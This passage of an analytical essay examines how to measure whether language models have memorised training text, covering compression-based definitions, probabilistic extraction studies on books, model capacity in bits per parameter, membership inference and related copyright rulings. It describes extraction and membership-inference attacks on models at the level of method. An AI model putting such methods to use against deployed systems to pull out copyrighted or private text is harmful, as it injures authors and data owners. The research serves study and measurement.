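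A better threshold would be the compression ratio that a program achieves without having stored the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that an ordinary compressor or a language model not trained on the text could provide this ratio, but they used a threshold of 1 in their experiments. They set aside prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000", which raise the same problem as the repeated "34", because their main concern is creative work.

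### Ten bits for fifty tokens

Probabilistic extraction avoids searching for a prompt. The investigator gives the model a passage from a book and calculates the probability that the model would continue with the exact words that follow. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues did this for 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, using the first 50 tokens as a prefix and the rest as the target. They counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001.

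A probability of 0.001 corresponds to a code length of about 10 bits, or 0.2 bits for each of the 50 tokens. Fifty tokens of English are about 200 characters, which take 1,600 bits as plain text. At the typical compression ratios in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), gzip would compress them to about 530 bits, and a language model adapted to that kind of text would compress them to about 160. The tested model therefore needs about 150 fewer bits than the adapted language model.

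But the 10 bits leave out the prefix. A program that starts from the weights alone must also contain those 50 tokens, which take about another 160 bits. The total of 170 bits is slightly more than it would take to encode the target using a model that hadn't stored it, so one extracted window doesn't satisfy Cohen and colleagues' definition. It shows only that a short program can produce the target when given both the weights and the prefix.

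A fair comparison gives the prefix to both sides. The prefix contains names, subject and style, and sometimes half of a stock phrase, all of which would help a model that had never seen the book. Cooper and colleagues tested how much a prefix helps, using books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. In one novel with about 62,000 targets, every target outside the copyright notice and popular quotations took at least 50 bits to encode, even with prefixes of up to 800 tokens. An ordinary prefix therefore doesn't explain why a target would take only 10 bits.

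The prefix also serves as an address, but it uses about 160 bits where 30 could distinguish a billion passages. If a model has stored a whole book, a program needs to include the address only once, because each passage is the prefix for the next. A longer prefix can also locate text that a shorter one misses. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. It yielded none of the 2025 novel at any prefix length, apart from the copyright notice, so the longer prefixes probably helped retrieve stored text.

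Most of the 200 books could be extracted only slightly or not at all. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and effectively all of *1984*, but less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* at a threshold of 0.01. Averaging over many books hides this variation. For the same model, only about 0.6% of sequences chosen at random from the whole collection were extractable.

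The target's length also matters. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with passages from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token targets, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and roughly 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

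They also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.001 with one measured for each book. They paired four books from Llama's training data with later books by the same authors and removed quotations of older material from the later books. The threshold was the highest probability of any remaining 50-token target. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21, or about 90 to 70 bits. By these thresholds, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

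Few people could extract those passages by sampling. If a passage has a probability of 10^-21, it takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted within 100,000 attempts. Someone who has the book can work out the 70 bits a decoder needs to produce the passage, which anyone else would have to guess.

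Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish memorised text from text that a user could realistically extract. Even "memorised" is somewhat too strong for passages near the threshold. If a passage ordinarily takes 160 bits to specify but only 70 with the model, the weights supply a little over half of the information. That is good evidence that the weights contain information about the passage, but it falls short of a stored copy.

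### From shared information to a common history

A large saving is a fact about a text and a set of weights as they are now. Concluding from it that the text and the weights have a common history requires four premises:

1. The weights shorten the description of x by many bits.
2. General background, such as the English language and well-known facts, doesn't account for the saving.
3. Neither computation nor chance creates a substantial amount of information about x.
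4. If two objects share a lot of information beyond the background, one influenced the other or a third influenced both.

Grünwald and Vitányi credit the premise about computation to Leonid Levin, who proved that no deterministic algorithm can increase the information in one string about another by more than a constant. The basic reason is that if a short program converts y into z, and another program recovers x from z, then running one after the other recovers x from y. So y already had nearly all the information about x that z has. *Algorithmic Statistics* proves the result for Grünwald and Vitányi's definition of shared information.

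Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that randomised procedures can't reliably create information about x either. The probability of producing 100 particular bits by chance is about 2^-100. If the weights contain thousands of bits about a novel, those bits must have come from the training data or the training code. A training script could have the novel typed into it, and the constant in Levin's theorem accounts for this because it depends on the program.

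Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) link shared information to causal history in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. They represent objects as points in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Under their condition, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, only the object's own effects provide further information about it. Two objects with no causal connection therefore share no information.

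They derive this condition from a model in which a short program computes each object from its causes and its own additional input. The model assumes that these additional inputs are independent of each other. Nobody can prove this for two real authors, but a matching page of a novel is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The length of a match isn't enough by itself to show copying. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, which turn out to be the digits of π. A short program prints them, so the two strings share little information, and the match could easily be a coincidence rather than a sign that the two people communicated.

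Failing to find a saving doesn't rule out a causal path, because strong encryption can hide the relation between a text and its source from every efficient test.

If a novel came out before a model was trained, the model can't have influenced the novel, so either the novel influenced the model's weights or the two share a common source. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) builds on Janzing and Schölkopf's work and shows how little observation alone can establish. In an abstract model of reproduction, no test that uses only the observed history can determine whether a machine was built from its own description or copied by its surroundings. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention. For a language model, the natural intervention is to train it again without the text.

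The premise about background is the weakest. Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with the genomes of two unrelated people, which share a great deal of information because both people are human. Only shared information beyond a general description of the human genome suggests a closer relationship. Whether two objects count as causally linked therefore depends on the chosen background.

Nobody has a complete description of the background for English prose, and a better one would shrink the measured saving. That could matter for a passage that takes 70 bits instead of 160, but hardly for a whole novel recovered from six tokens. The first premise also requires K(x) to be large, which nobody can prove, though few people would expect a page of a novel to have a hidden short program.

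Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't show how the text got into the model. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Four short stretches scored as extractable, all of them famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 had most likely learned them from other pages that quote the same sources.

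## Why trained models do not behave like Turing machines

The phrase "given the model" has two meanings, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can treat a model as an interactive program or as a fixed string. If the weights θ are treated as a string, the definition of K(x|θ) allows any program to read and decode them. When the model is run, it only takes a context and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The theorems about conditional complexity apply to the string, while most experiments on language models study the model as run.

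### Storing without printing, and printing without storing

Suppose an engineer compresses a 77,000-word novel to 770,000 bits, encrypts the result with a 128-bit key, and hides it in a 70-billion-parameter model that never trained on the novel. This means overwriting the last bit of about one parameter in 90,000, which should not noticeably affect the model's output. No ordinary prompt will make the model print the novel. But a program that contains the key, the rule for finding the bits and the decoding routine might take 10,000 bits. In that case K(x|θ) is at most 10,000 while K(x) is near 770,000, so on the string reading the weights hold an almost perfect copy.

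Destroying the key doesn't change this. K(x|θ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the novel from the weights, whether or not anyone can find it, and some program contains the right 128 bits. An investigator with both the novel and the weights still couldn't confirm the copy is there, because the encrypted digits look like noise to anyone without the key. But if the engineer had encrypted the novel with a key of 770,000 random bits, using each bit only once, a program would need all of those bits to recover the novel, and the weights alone would hold no information about it.

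A prompt can contain the text that the model is asked to produce, as when a user pastes a 500-word passage and asks the model to repeat it. The passage's code length given that prompt is almost zero, although the weights contribute only the ability to repeat. The same happens when a chatbot repeats a news article that it has just fetched with a search tool. Counting the prompt as part of the program corrects this, because the code length then includes the passage's full 5,000 bits, but the correction isn't possible when a code length is quoted without its prompt.

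### A stored string with nothing to save

Even if the weights are treated as a string, conditional complexity can miss memorisation of the pseudorandom test text. The text is 96,000 bits long, and a standard generator produces it from a 128-bit seed. Suppose that a program containing the seed and a call to the generator takes 500 bits. Suppose also that a model has memorised the whole text after meeting it many times in training, and that another 500-bit program recovers it from the weights. Having the weights then saves 500 − 500 = 0 bits. Even if the recovery program had zero length, the saving would be only 500 bits, about half a percent of what the model has memorised.

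Suppose a second model has learned, equally well, another string of 96,000 bits that actually came from coin tosses. The saving is now 95,500 bits. The two models behave the same way, and no efficient test can tell the two strings apart.

The first string contains only 500 bits of information, so the weights can't hold more than that about it, and one could defend the score on that basis. But the string's owner still loses as much when the model prints it as the owner of the random string would. Scheffler and colleagues suggest that an honest account of how a work was made gives a fair upper bound on its complexity. Here that account is the seed and the generator, so an owner who gave it would defeat their own claim that the model copied the string.

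A limit on running time doesn't solve the problem. If the generator finishes in a million steps, the time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is still 500 bits for any limit t above that, and Levin's complexity (length plus the logarithm of the running time) is only 520. Neither measure counts the work of finding the program. Using the best result from a set of practical compressors instead brings the figure back to about 96,000 bits, but the score then depends on which compressors exist.

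Cohen and colleagues prove that every efficient check of complexity must sometimes fail, assuming there is a pseudorandom generator that stretches d bits to d^4. With d = 100, an attacker prepares a string x of 100 million bits either by tossing coins or by running the generator on a 100-bit seed. The first 99,990,000 bits of x serve as the "model". The extraction program contains the remaining 10,000 bits and appends them to the model.

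If x came from coin tosses, K(x) is about 100 million, and the program has extracted x with a quality of 0.9999. If x came from the generator, K(x) is about 100 bits plus a constant. The 10,000-bit program is then far longer than a description of x that doesn't use the model, so under the definition it has extracted nothing. A verifier is given the program, the string and the model, and must decide which case holds. Any efficient verifier that did noticeably better than guessing would also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which is impossible by assumption.

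Considering only fast programs leads to the same obstacle. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for a noticeable fraction of strings. Secure encryption is possible under the same condition, so an efficient and reliable way to compute K^t would mean that modern cryptography is broken.

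For ordinary prose, where a hidden seed is implausible, this matters much less.

### Information under a time limit

The string reading would be useless if it ignored running time. Suppose training is exactly reproducible, and the background contains the training script, its random seed and every training document except one 5,000-bit passage, x. A short program could retrain the model with each possible passage until the weights matched θ exactly. If no other passage produces the same weights, the program prints x. K(x|θ) given this background is therefore tiny, and the same argument applies to each of the other documents, including those that changed only the last digits of a few parameters.

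The search would need up to 2^5,000 training runs. Levin's measure adds 5,000 bits for those runs and 83 bits for the 10^25 operations in each, so the program saves nothing compared with writing out the passage. A complexity measure must therefore count running time in some way.

Charging for time, however, undermines the symmetry of shared information, because the proof of symmetry relies on exhaustive search. Take a function f that maps 256-bit strings one-to-one onto 256-bit strings, and suppose it is easy to compute but takes 2^128 steps to invert. Let x be random and y = f(x). Leaving out small constants, Levin's cost gives:

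| Quantity | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| y alone | 256 |
| y given x | about 0 |
| x alone | 256 |
| x given y | about 128 |

So x contains 256 bits about y, while y contains only 128 about x.

Luc Longpré and Osamu Watanabe showed in 1995 that if time-bounded information is symmetric, one-way functions can't exist. In 2023, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues proved the converse in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, for a version of K^t in which programs may read a shared random string. For this version, one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient procedure generates pairs (x, y) for which symmetry often fails. They also showed, for slightly longer running times, that if one-way functions don't exist, the time-bounded and unbounded complexities are nearly equal for most strings that an efficient procedure can generate.

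Symmetry of information fails for Levin's complexity measure, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. Detlef Ronneburger proved this for deterministic programs in 2004, and *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) extended it to randomised ones. The 2026 paper also shows that when all the programs may read some extra material, the usual equation can be wrong by an amount proportional to the length of the strings. Derivation similarity also uses Levin's measure and a shared background, but its programs are deterministic, so this stronger result doesn't automatically apply.

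Because of this asymmetry, a work can have a high derivation similarity to a novel even if nobody can recover the novel from it. Suppose someone publishes a list of 375 cryptographic hashes, one for each page or so of a novel, at 256 bits each. Anyone with the novel can compute the list with a short program, while anyone without it has to type out all 96,000 bits. The list's derivation similarity to the novel is therefore about 96,000 bits, although no reader could recover a sentence from it. Training also turns texts into numbers that may be easy to compute and hard to reverse, so a high score for a model's weights would not show that they contain a recoverable copy. A test for a stored copy has to measure how easily the text can be produced from the weights.

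*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps locate the source of the asymmetry by studying programs that may guess, as long as every run prints either the right string or a failure symbol. For such a program, "the 256-bit string that f maps to y" is a short description, even though nobody can feasibly find the string from it. If these programs may also use randomness, symmetry holds for most pairs that an efficient procedure generates. It probably still fails for some pairs, since otherwise several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different would be the same.

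Being able to guess without limit is like being a plaintiff who already has the book. The plaintiff only has to check the book against the weights, while somebody without it has to search for the text. An author can therefore find a clear trace of a passage in a model even when people without the book can't recover it.

### What a transformer can compute

A running model has limits that a Turing machine doesn't. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes every token through a fixed number of layers, often fewer than 100, however hard the question is. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A model that must answer with its next token can therefore take only as many sequential steps as it has layers.

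Complexity theorists have proved that constant-depth circuits, built from gates that take something like a majority vote, can compute everything that such a transformer can compute at limited numerical precision. Most of them also believe that such circuits can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. A Turing machine can do this by updating a short record of their positions after each swap.

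Letting the model write intermediate tokens and read them back removes the limit. If the number of intermediate steps can grow polynomially with the input length, suitable transformers can solve the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps and memory, they can simulate any Turing machine. There is even a fixed transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. But in these proofs a theorist chooses the weights, and nothing guarantees that training on text will find similar ones.

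The machine constant between two programming languages is the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. If an investigator defined K with a model as the machine and prompts as its programs, an interpreter would be a prompt that makes one model imitate another. Writing out a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes 1.1 trillion bits, while a prompt of a million tokens holds roughly 16 million. So even if a model could follow such a prompt, there would be no useful bound on how much the shortest prompts for two models can differ in length.

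That enormous constant is the content of the weights, which is what we are investigating, so it is better to keep the weights out of the machine. If the machine is an ordinary programming language and programs can read the weights θ as input, the constant shrinks to the length of a compiler. The model as run is then one of many programs for decoding θ.

Some theorists have proposed that trained models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal universal predictor that averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If the models did this, their code lengths would come close to K for any text with a pattern. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that ordinary training doesn't produce such a predictor. The training objective rewards matching the data's next-token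 probabilities and doesn't itself favour short programs.

Twenty-six model checkpoints were tested on sequences from a set of 177,591 small programs and compared with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that averages many methods and gives this code a tenth of the weight assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it never needs more than log2 10 = 3.32 extra bits. After 24 symbols, the best checkpoint had needed 4.5 bits more than the simple code, the median 36.5 more and the worst 128 more.

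The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Over 256 symbols, the three best checkpoints fell 7 to 13 bits behind and then stayed there, as would an averaging predictor that gave the simple code a smaller weight. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, and part of their loss came from expecting symbols that the programs never print. A fixed loss of 13 bits is negligible for a chapter of a novel, but it would matter for 2 to the power 100, whose 31 digits take only 103 bits to write out. For a text that short, a model's code length may reflect its uncertainty about the task more than anything it has stored.

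### Why code lengths move

Arithmetic decoding is only one way to get x from the weights, so code length is an upper bound on K(x|θ), and each prompt gives a different one. If q is a prompt,

K(x|θ) ≤ length of q + code length of x after q + constant

Suppose a model needs 1,500 bits to encode a passage without a prompt, but only 300 when prompted with the title and chapter number, which take another 100 bits to encode. The prompt lowers the upper bound on the passage's complexity to 400 bits, so the original bound was at least 1,100 bits too high, ignoring constants. A better prompt might lower the bound further, and no experiment can show that the best prompt has been found.

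Decoding settings also change the figure, even when the weights stay the same. The temperature setting controls how strongly probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, a 50-token passage takes 50 bits if the correct token always has a probability of 0.5 and the alternatives have 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to add up to one. This raises the correct token's probability to 0.73 and reduces the passage to 23 bits.

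If the correct token at one position is instead the alternative with a probability of 0.25, the passage takes 51 bits at a temperature of 1, which is only one extra bit. But greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it can never produce the passage exactly. The passage's code length under greedy decoding is therefore infinite, and the model fails every greedy test on it.

An investigator who wants to know what the weights contain can use the lowest of these bounds, as long as the program includes the settings. To predict what users will see, the investigator needs a bound obtained with the deployed product's settings, even if another configuration gives a lower one.

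Arithmetic coding works only if the encoder and decoder compute identical probabilities. Computers round as they add, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities on different chips, or when a server processes several requests together. One such difference can make the decoder output nonsense from that point on. A complete program therefore has to specify how the arithmetic is done, although this adds little to its length.

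Developers also often compress a model by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits each to 8. This barely changes most of the text the model produces, but it would erase the encrypted novel, which is stored in the last digits of the weights. Treated as a string, the rounded model is therefore a different object that no longer contains a copy of the novel, even though it behaves almost the same as before when run.

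### Is one practical machine enough?

A practical investigator may answer that none of this matters if everyone uses the same machine. If investigators compare texts or models using the same programming language, compressors, way of running the model and search budget, any constant that the setup adds will be the same on both sides.

Conditional complexity works well for comparing two long texts given one model. The same procedure extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. No plausible change of programming language or compressor would reverse that result.

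Comparing two models is harder, because the same prompt may suit one better than the other. Suppose two models hold the same book equally well, but one has been trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text. This training might add 30 bits to the code length of the opening words, after which both models predict the text equally well. If the target is only the first 50 tokens, the extra 30 bits are enough to look like a difference in storage, but they are negligible over the whole book. A fair comparison should therefore use long texts, search separately for the best prompt for each model, and include the prompt's length in the total.

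Nobody can find the short program for the pseudorandom string or the encrypted novel, and fixing the machine's language doesn't make it easier to find. A practical test can therefore provide strong evidence that a model holds a copy, but a negative result shows only that the decoding methods tried didn't recover one.

### Do the weights contain the text?

Lawyers also disagree over the two readings. United States law treats an object as a copy if a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" from it, including with the aid of a machine, but the statute doesn't specify which machine.

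A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They think such a model may itself count as a copy. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reject the inference from memorisation to copy. They argue that courts have treated PDF and MP3 files as copies because standard software reproduces the work from them. An encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key contains just as much information, but arguably isn't a copy.

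They add that extraction attacks are unreliable and depend on what the attacker already knows. The attacks also can't distinguish a hard drive that stores a file from one where the file has been deleted but an expert could restore it. They also draw a comparison with brain scans. Researchers have reconstructed pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them, using software that had learned from many other images and could fill in missing detail. Few people would conclude from this that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

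The encrypted PDF is a good objection to a rule that accepts any decoding program. The objection about prior knowledge is weaker, because anything the attacker supplies counts towards the program's length. In the brain-scan case, much of the detail comes from the reconstruction software, and counting that software as part of the program would reveal this. The Harry Potter extraction is much closer to opening a file than to interpreting a scan, because the researchers supplied six tokens and about 100 lines of code and obtained a whole book that the general-purpose software for running models doesn't contain.

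The word "compression" has added to the confusion. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about training on books, the plaintiffs' expert compared training to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some detail. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag calls this comparison technically accurate but misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, by rules its designers chose in advance, but a language model memorises unevenly, and nobody can reliably predict which works it will retain. The extraction results support Sag on this point. Training compresses every book in the data, so calling it compression doesn't show which books the model has stored. Sag doesn't deny that evidence about a particular book can help show whether the model stored it.

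Two courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In Munich, a regional court ruled for GEMA, the German society that manages musicians' rights, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Haviv and colleagues report that the court accepted that a model can itself be a copy of works encoded in its weights. In London, the High Court rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs.

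TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, a commentary on both rulings, sides with the London court. It argues that copyright gives authors a right over reproduction, not memorisation, and that a claimant should have to prove that a model can reproduce the specific work. That requirement is sensible, and extraction experiments can meet it for some books. The commentary goes too far in treating Harry Potter and *1984* as outliers, because later tests with thresholds calibrated for each book found more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Hunger Games* in the same model.

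The rulings disagree more about the law than about the facts. A chatbot may well have stored a famous lyric while an image generator has not stored most of an agency's photographs, so both courts could be right about the models before them.

Getty took its defeat to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's case was still under appeal when the Munich court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. That judgment was not final either. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, lists six songs in dispute, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. A central question in the case was whether the AI stores the songs, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht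 stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026).

Courts can sometimes avoid that question by looking only at a model's output. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports an opinion in which an adviser to the EU's top court suggested that Google may be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Liability for a response depends on the model as it is run, and can arise even if the chatbot had just retrieved the text from a web page.

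## Subtracting what a reference model already predicts

To claim that a model's weights save 90 bits on a passage, an investigator has to know how many bits the passage would take without those weights. An ordinary compressor overestimates this number, so Morris and colleagues estimate it with a second language model. They count as memorised only the bits that the trained model saves beyond this reference model, which represents general knowledge.

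### The ratio of two probabilities

They define the quantity as a difference between two description lengths:

unintended memorisation of x = H(x|reference) − H(x|reference, trained model)

H(x|y) can be either Shannon's conditional entropy, which is an average over many texts, or the conditional complexity K(x|y) of a single text. Any information about x that the trained model shares with the reference model counts as generalisation.

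Morris and colleagues estimate both terms from probabilities. Given only the reference, x takes about −log2 p_ref(x) bits. Given both models, a decoder can use whichever one gives x the higher probability, at the price of one bit to say which. Ignoring that bit, x takes −log2 of the larger of the two probabilities. If the reference's probability is larger, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. If the trained model's is larger, the difference is log2 p_model(x) − log2 p_ref(x). Therefore

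unintended memorisation ≈ the larger of 0 and log2 [p_model(x) / p_ref(x)]

Suppose the reference model has learned to multiply, and gives each of the 31 digits of 2 to the power 100 a probability of 0.9. Encoding the number with the reference then takes 4.7 bits. A model trained on the number many times gives each digit a probability of 0.99, so encoding it takes 0.4 bits. The difference, about 4 bits, is that model's unintended memorisation. This holds even if it has stored all 31 digits, because anyone with the reference needs only 4.7 bits to recover them.

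A 50-token passage from a novel might take 150 bits to encode with the reference model (3 bits a token) and 5 bits with the trained model (0.1 bits a token). The unintended memorisation is the difference, 145 bits, which no skill of the reference model can account for.

The estimator does better than the definition it approximates on the 96,000-bit pseudorandom string. The definition gives at most about 500 bits, because the string can be generated from a hidden seed. But no reference model can predict the digits, so the estimate is close to 96,000 bits.

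Each term is an upper bound on a description length, so the difference between them can be too high or too low. Choosing one model for the whole text is also crude. Suppose the trained model does 2 bits worse than the reference on each of the first 25 tokens of a passage, and 2 bits better on each of the last 25. The totals match, so the estimate is zero. A decoder that switched from the reference to the trained model halfway through would need about 6 bits to specify where to switch, but would save 50 bits.

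Morris and colleagues add up the values for a dataset's texts to get a total. They prove that for independently drawn texts, the sum of the true values can't exceed what the model has memorised about the dataset as a whole, which in turn can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. But the sum can underestimate what the model has memorised about the dataset. For example, a model that stored only the positions where two random strings differ would hold no information about either string alone, but a great deal about the pair.

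### Measuring capacity with random strings

In this framework, a model's capacity is the most information it can memorise about any dataset. To measure it, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704 bits.

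Random data isolates storage because it contains nothing to generalise. A model that learns grammar from one set of sentences can encode new sentences in fewer bits, but learning one random string doesn't help it encode the next. The researchers also know the true distribution, so they don't need to train a reference model. Any code length reliably below 704 bits must come from information about that particular string.

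Even a finite random dataset contains accidental biases that a network can exploit, as Ziming Liu points out in *Memory 1*. For example, some tokens will appear slightly more often than others. But the expected saving from knowing all 2,048 token frequencies is only about 1,500 bits for the whole dataset, however large it is. That is trivial for a model that stores millions of bits, and the biases are specific to that dataset anyway.

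As the number of strings grew, the total amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. The plateau was roughly proportional to the model's size, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 complete strings. Given 50,000 strings, it could save an average of only 72 bits on each.

Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not increase storage, at least under ordinary training. The capacity figure measures the information that training stores and that is detectable when the model runs, which is much less than the weights could hold as a string of bits.

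### How firm is the figure of 3.6 bits?

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, come close to replicating the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. They trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on the same kind of random strings and measured 3.95 bits per parameter, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Strings the model hadn't seen showed almost no saving, as expected.

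The result depended on how long the model was trained, though. After 16,000 training steps the same model had stored only 3.04 bits per parameter. It reached 3.62 after 64,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly. Tan and colleagues also studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and the amount depended a good deal on where in the network the adapter sat.

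The estimator can also miss what a model has learned about a string. A model already trained on English assigns higher probability to English text, so it needs far more than 704 bits to encode a random string. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, starts at 1,068. If training reduces this to 750 bits, the model has learned something about the string, but the estimate is zero because 750 is still above 704. On datasets much larger than an adapter could hold, the estimate was sometimes zero for every string.

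Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a much lower constant on a different task. They trained small transformers to attach one random label to each short input and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. The constant evidently depends on the combination of architecture, task and training procedure.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, arguing that earlier studies tuned too few training settings and trained too briefly. With a fixed number of steps, a model also sees each item less often as the dataset grows, which could make a training failure look like a storage limit. They trained one-layer models on random facts for up to 40,000 passes and searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

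Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. The figure is much higher if the embedding table (the list of numbers that represents each token) is left out. The narrowest model that learned 49,920 facts had just 4,617 parameters outside the table, or about 150 bits for each. But every entity in these experiments had its own row in the table, so the table grew with the facts, and at that size it held 99% of the parameters. The 150-bit figure therefore does not show that a whole model can hold vastly more than Morris and colleagues found. Basareh and colleagues' point about tuning still stands, since the models needed to be much wider when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size.

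Small models trained extensively on random data seem to store a few bits per parameter. All these measurements are lower bounds, because a better training method might let the models store more.

The figure may not apply to a commercial model. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a real model's room for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, because regularisation discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge crowds it out. The paper does not measure this, but its argument seems plausible.

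A model's total capacity can't rule out that it has stored a particular book. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, or about 327,000 novels at 770,000 bits each. If only a thousandth of that capacity were available, the model could still store over 300. The average capacity per training token can't rule it out either. Spread over 10 trillion training tokens, 252 billion bits come to about 0.025 bits per token, or just over one bit for a 50-token passage, yet a model of this size could hold nearly all of a Harry Potter book.

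### Memorisation in ordinary text

For real text, Morris and colleagues used FineWeb, a large collection of web pages that had already been deduplicated. They cut the text into 64-token sequences and removed duplicates again, because the cutting had made 1–2% of the sequences identical. Otherwise, a model might appear to store a sequence after training on it once when it had trained on it many times.

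With little data, unintended memorisation rose as the dataset grew, since the models had room to store the details of each new sequence. Beyond a certain size it fell, because the models were learning patterns that held across many sequences, and the reference model had those patterns too. Morris and colleagues linked this change to grokking, a delayed shift from memorising to generalising, but the abstract of the later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word. Song and Ye also found that capacity alone doesn't predict when grokking begins.

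Extraction followed a similar pattern. Given the first 32 tokens of a sequence, models trained on the smallest datasets could complete every training example. As the datasets grew, the extraction rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for sequences the model had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that, with enough deduplicated data, generalisation explains all successful extraction.

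That conclusion is sound on average but too strong for individual texts. If a model can complete 1% of unseen sequences and 1.01% of a million training sequences, the two rates look the same, yet it may complete a hundred of the training sequences only because it stored them. The rates can also differ widely. In the Wikipedia test that Cooper and colleagues ran on OLMo 2 32B, the model completed a far larger share of the 50-token targets from its training data than of the later ones. Repetition is a likely reason, because websites copy Wikipedia freely, whereas the FineWeb experiment deliberately excluded repeated text.

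### Telling members from non-members

A model may store too little information about a text to reproduce it, but enough to reveal that it was trained on the text. Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues used the simplest version, which guesses "yes" when the text's code length is below a cutoff. They scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. In their setting, perfect guessing scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

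The attack was always at least as successful as extraction, and in some cases it scored 0.97 when no sequence could be extracted. This is possible because the attack can work when the model saves only a few of the bits needed to encode a sequence. If a 64-token sequence normally takes 192 bits and the model saves 20 of them, that may be enough to distinguish it from unseen sequences, but anyone trying to extract it would still have to supply the other 172.

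From their smaller models, they fitted a law for the score:

F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and r is the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The score is about 1 when r is close to zero and sinks towards 0.5 as r grows. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, as capacity over dataset size, but its constants produce the behaviour it describes only with dataset size on top.)

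To check the law, they used it to choose dataset sizes that should give particular scores on two larger models, and then trained those models:

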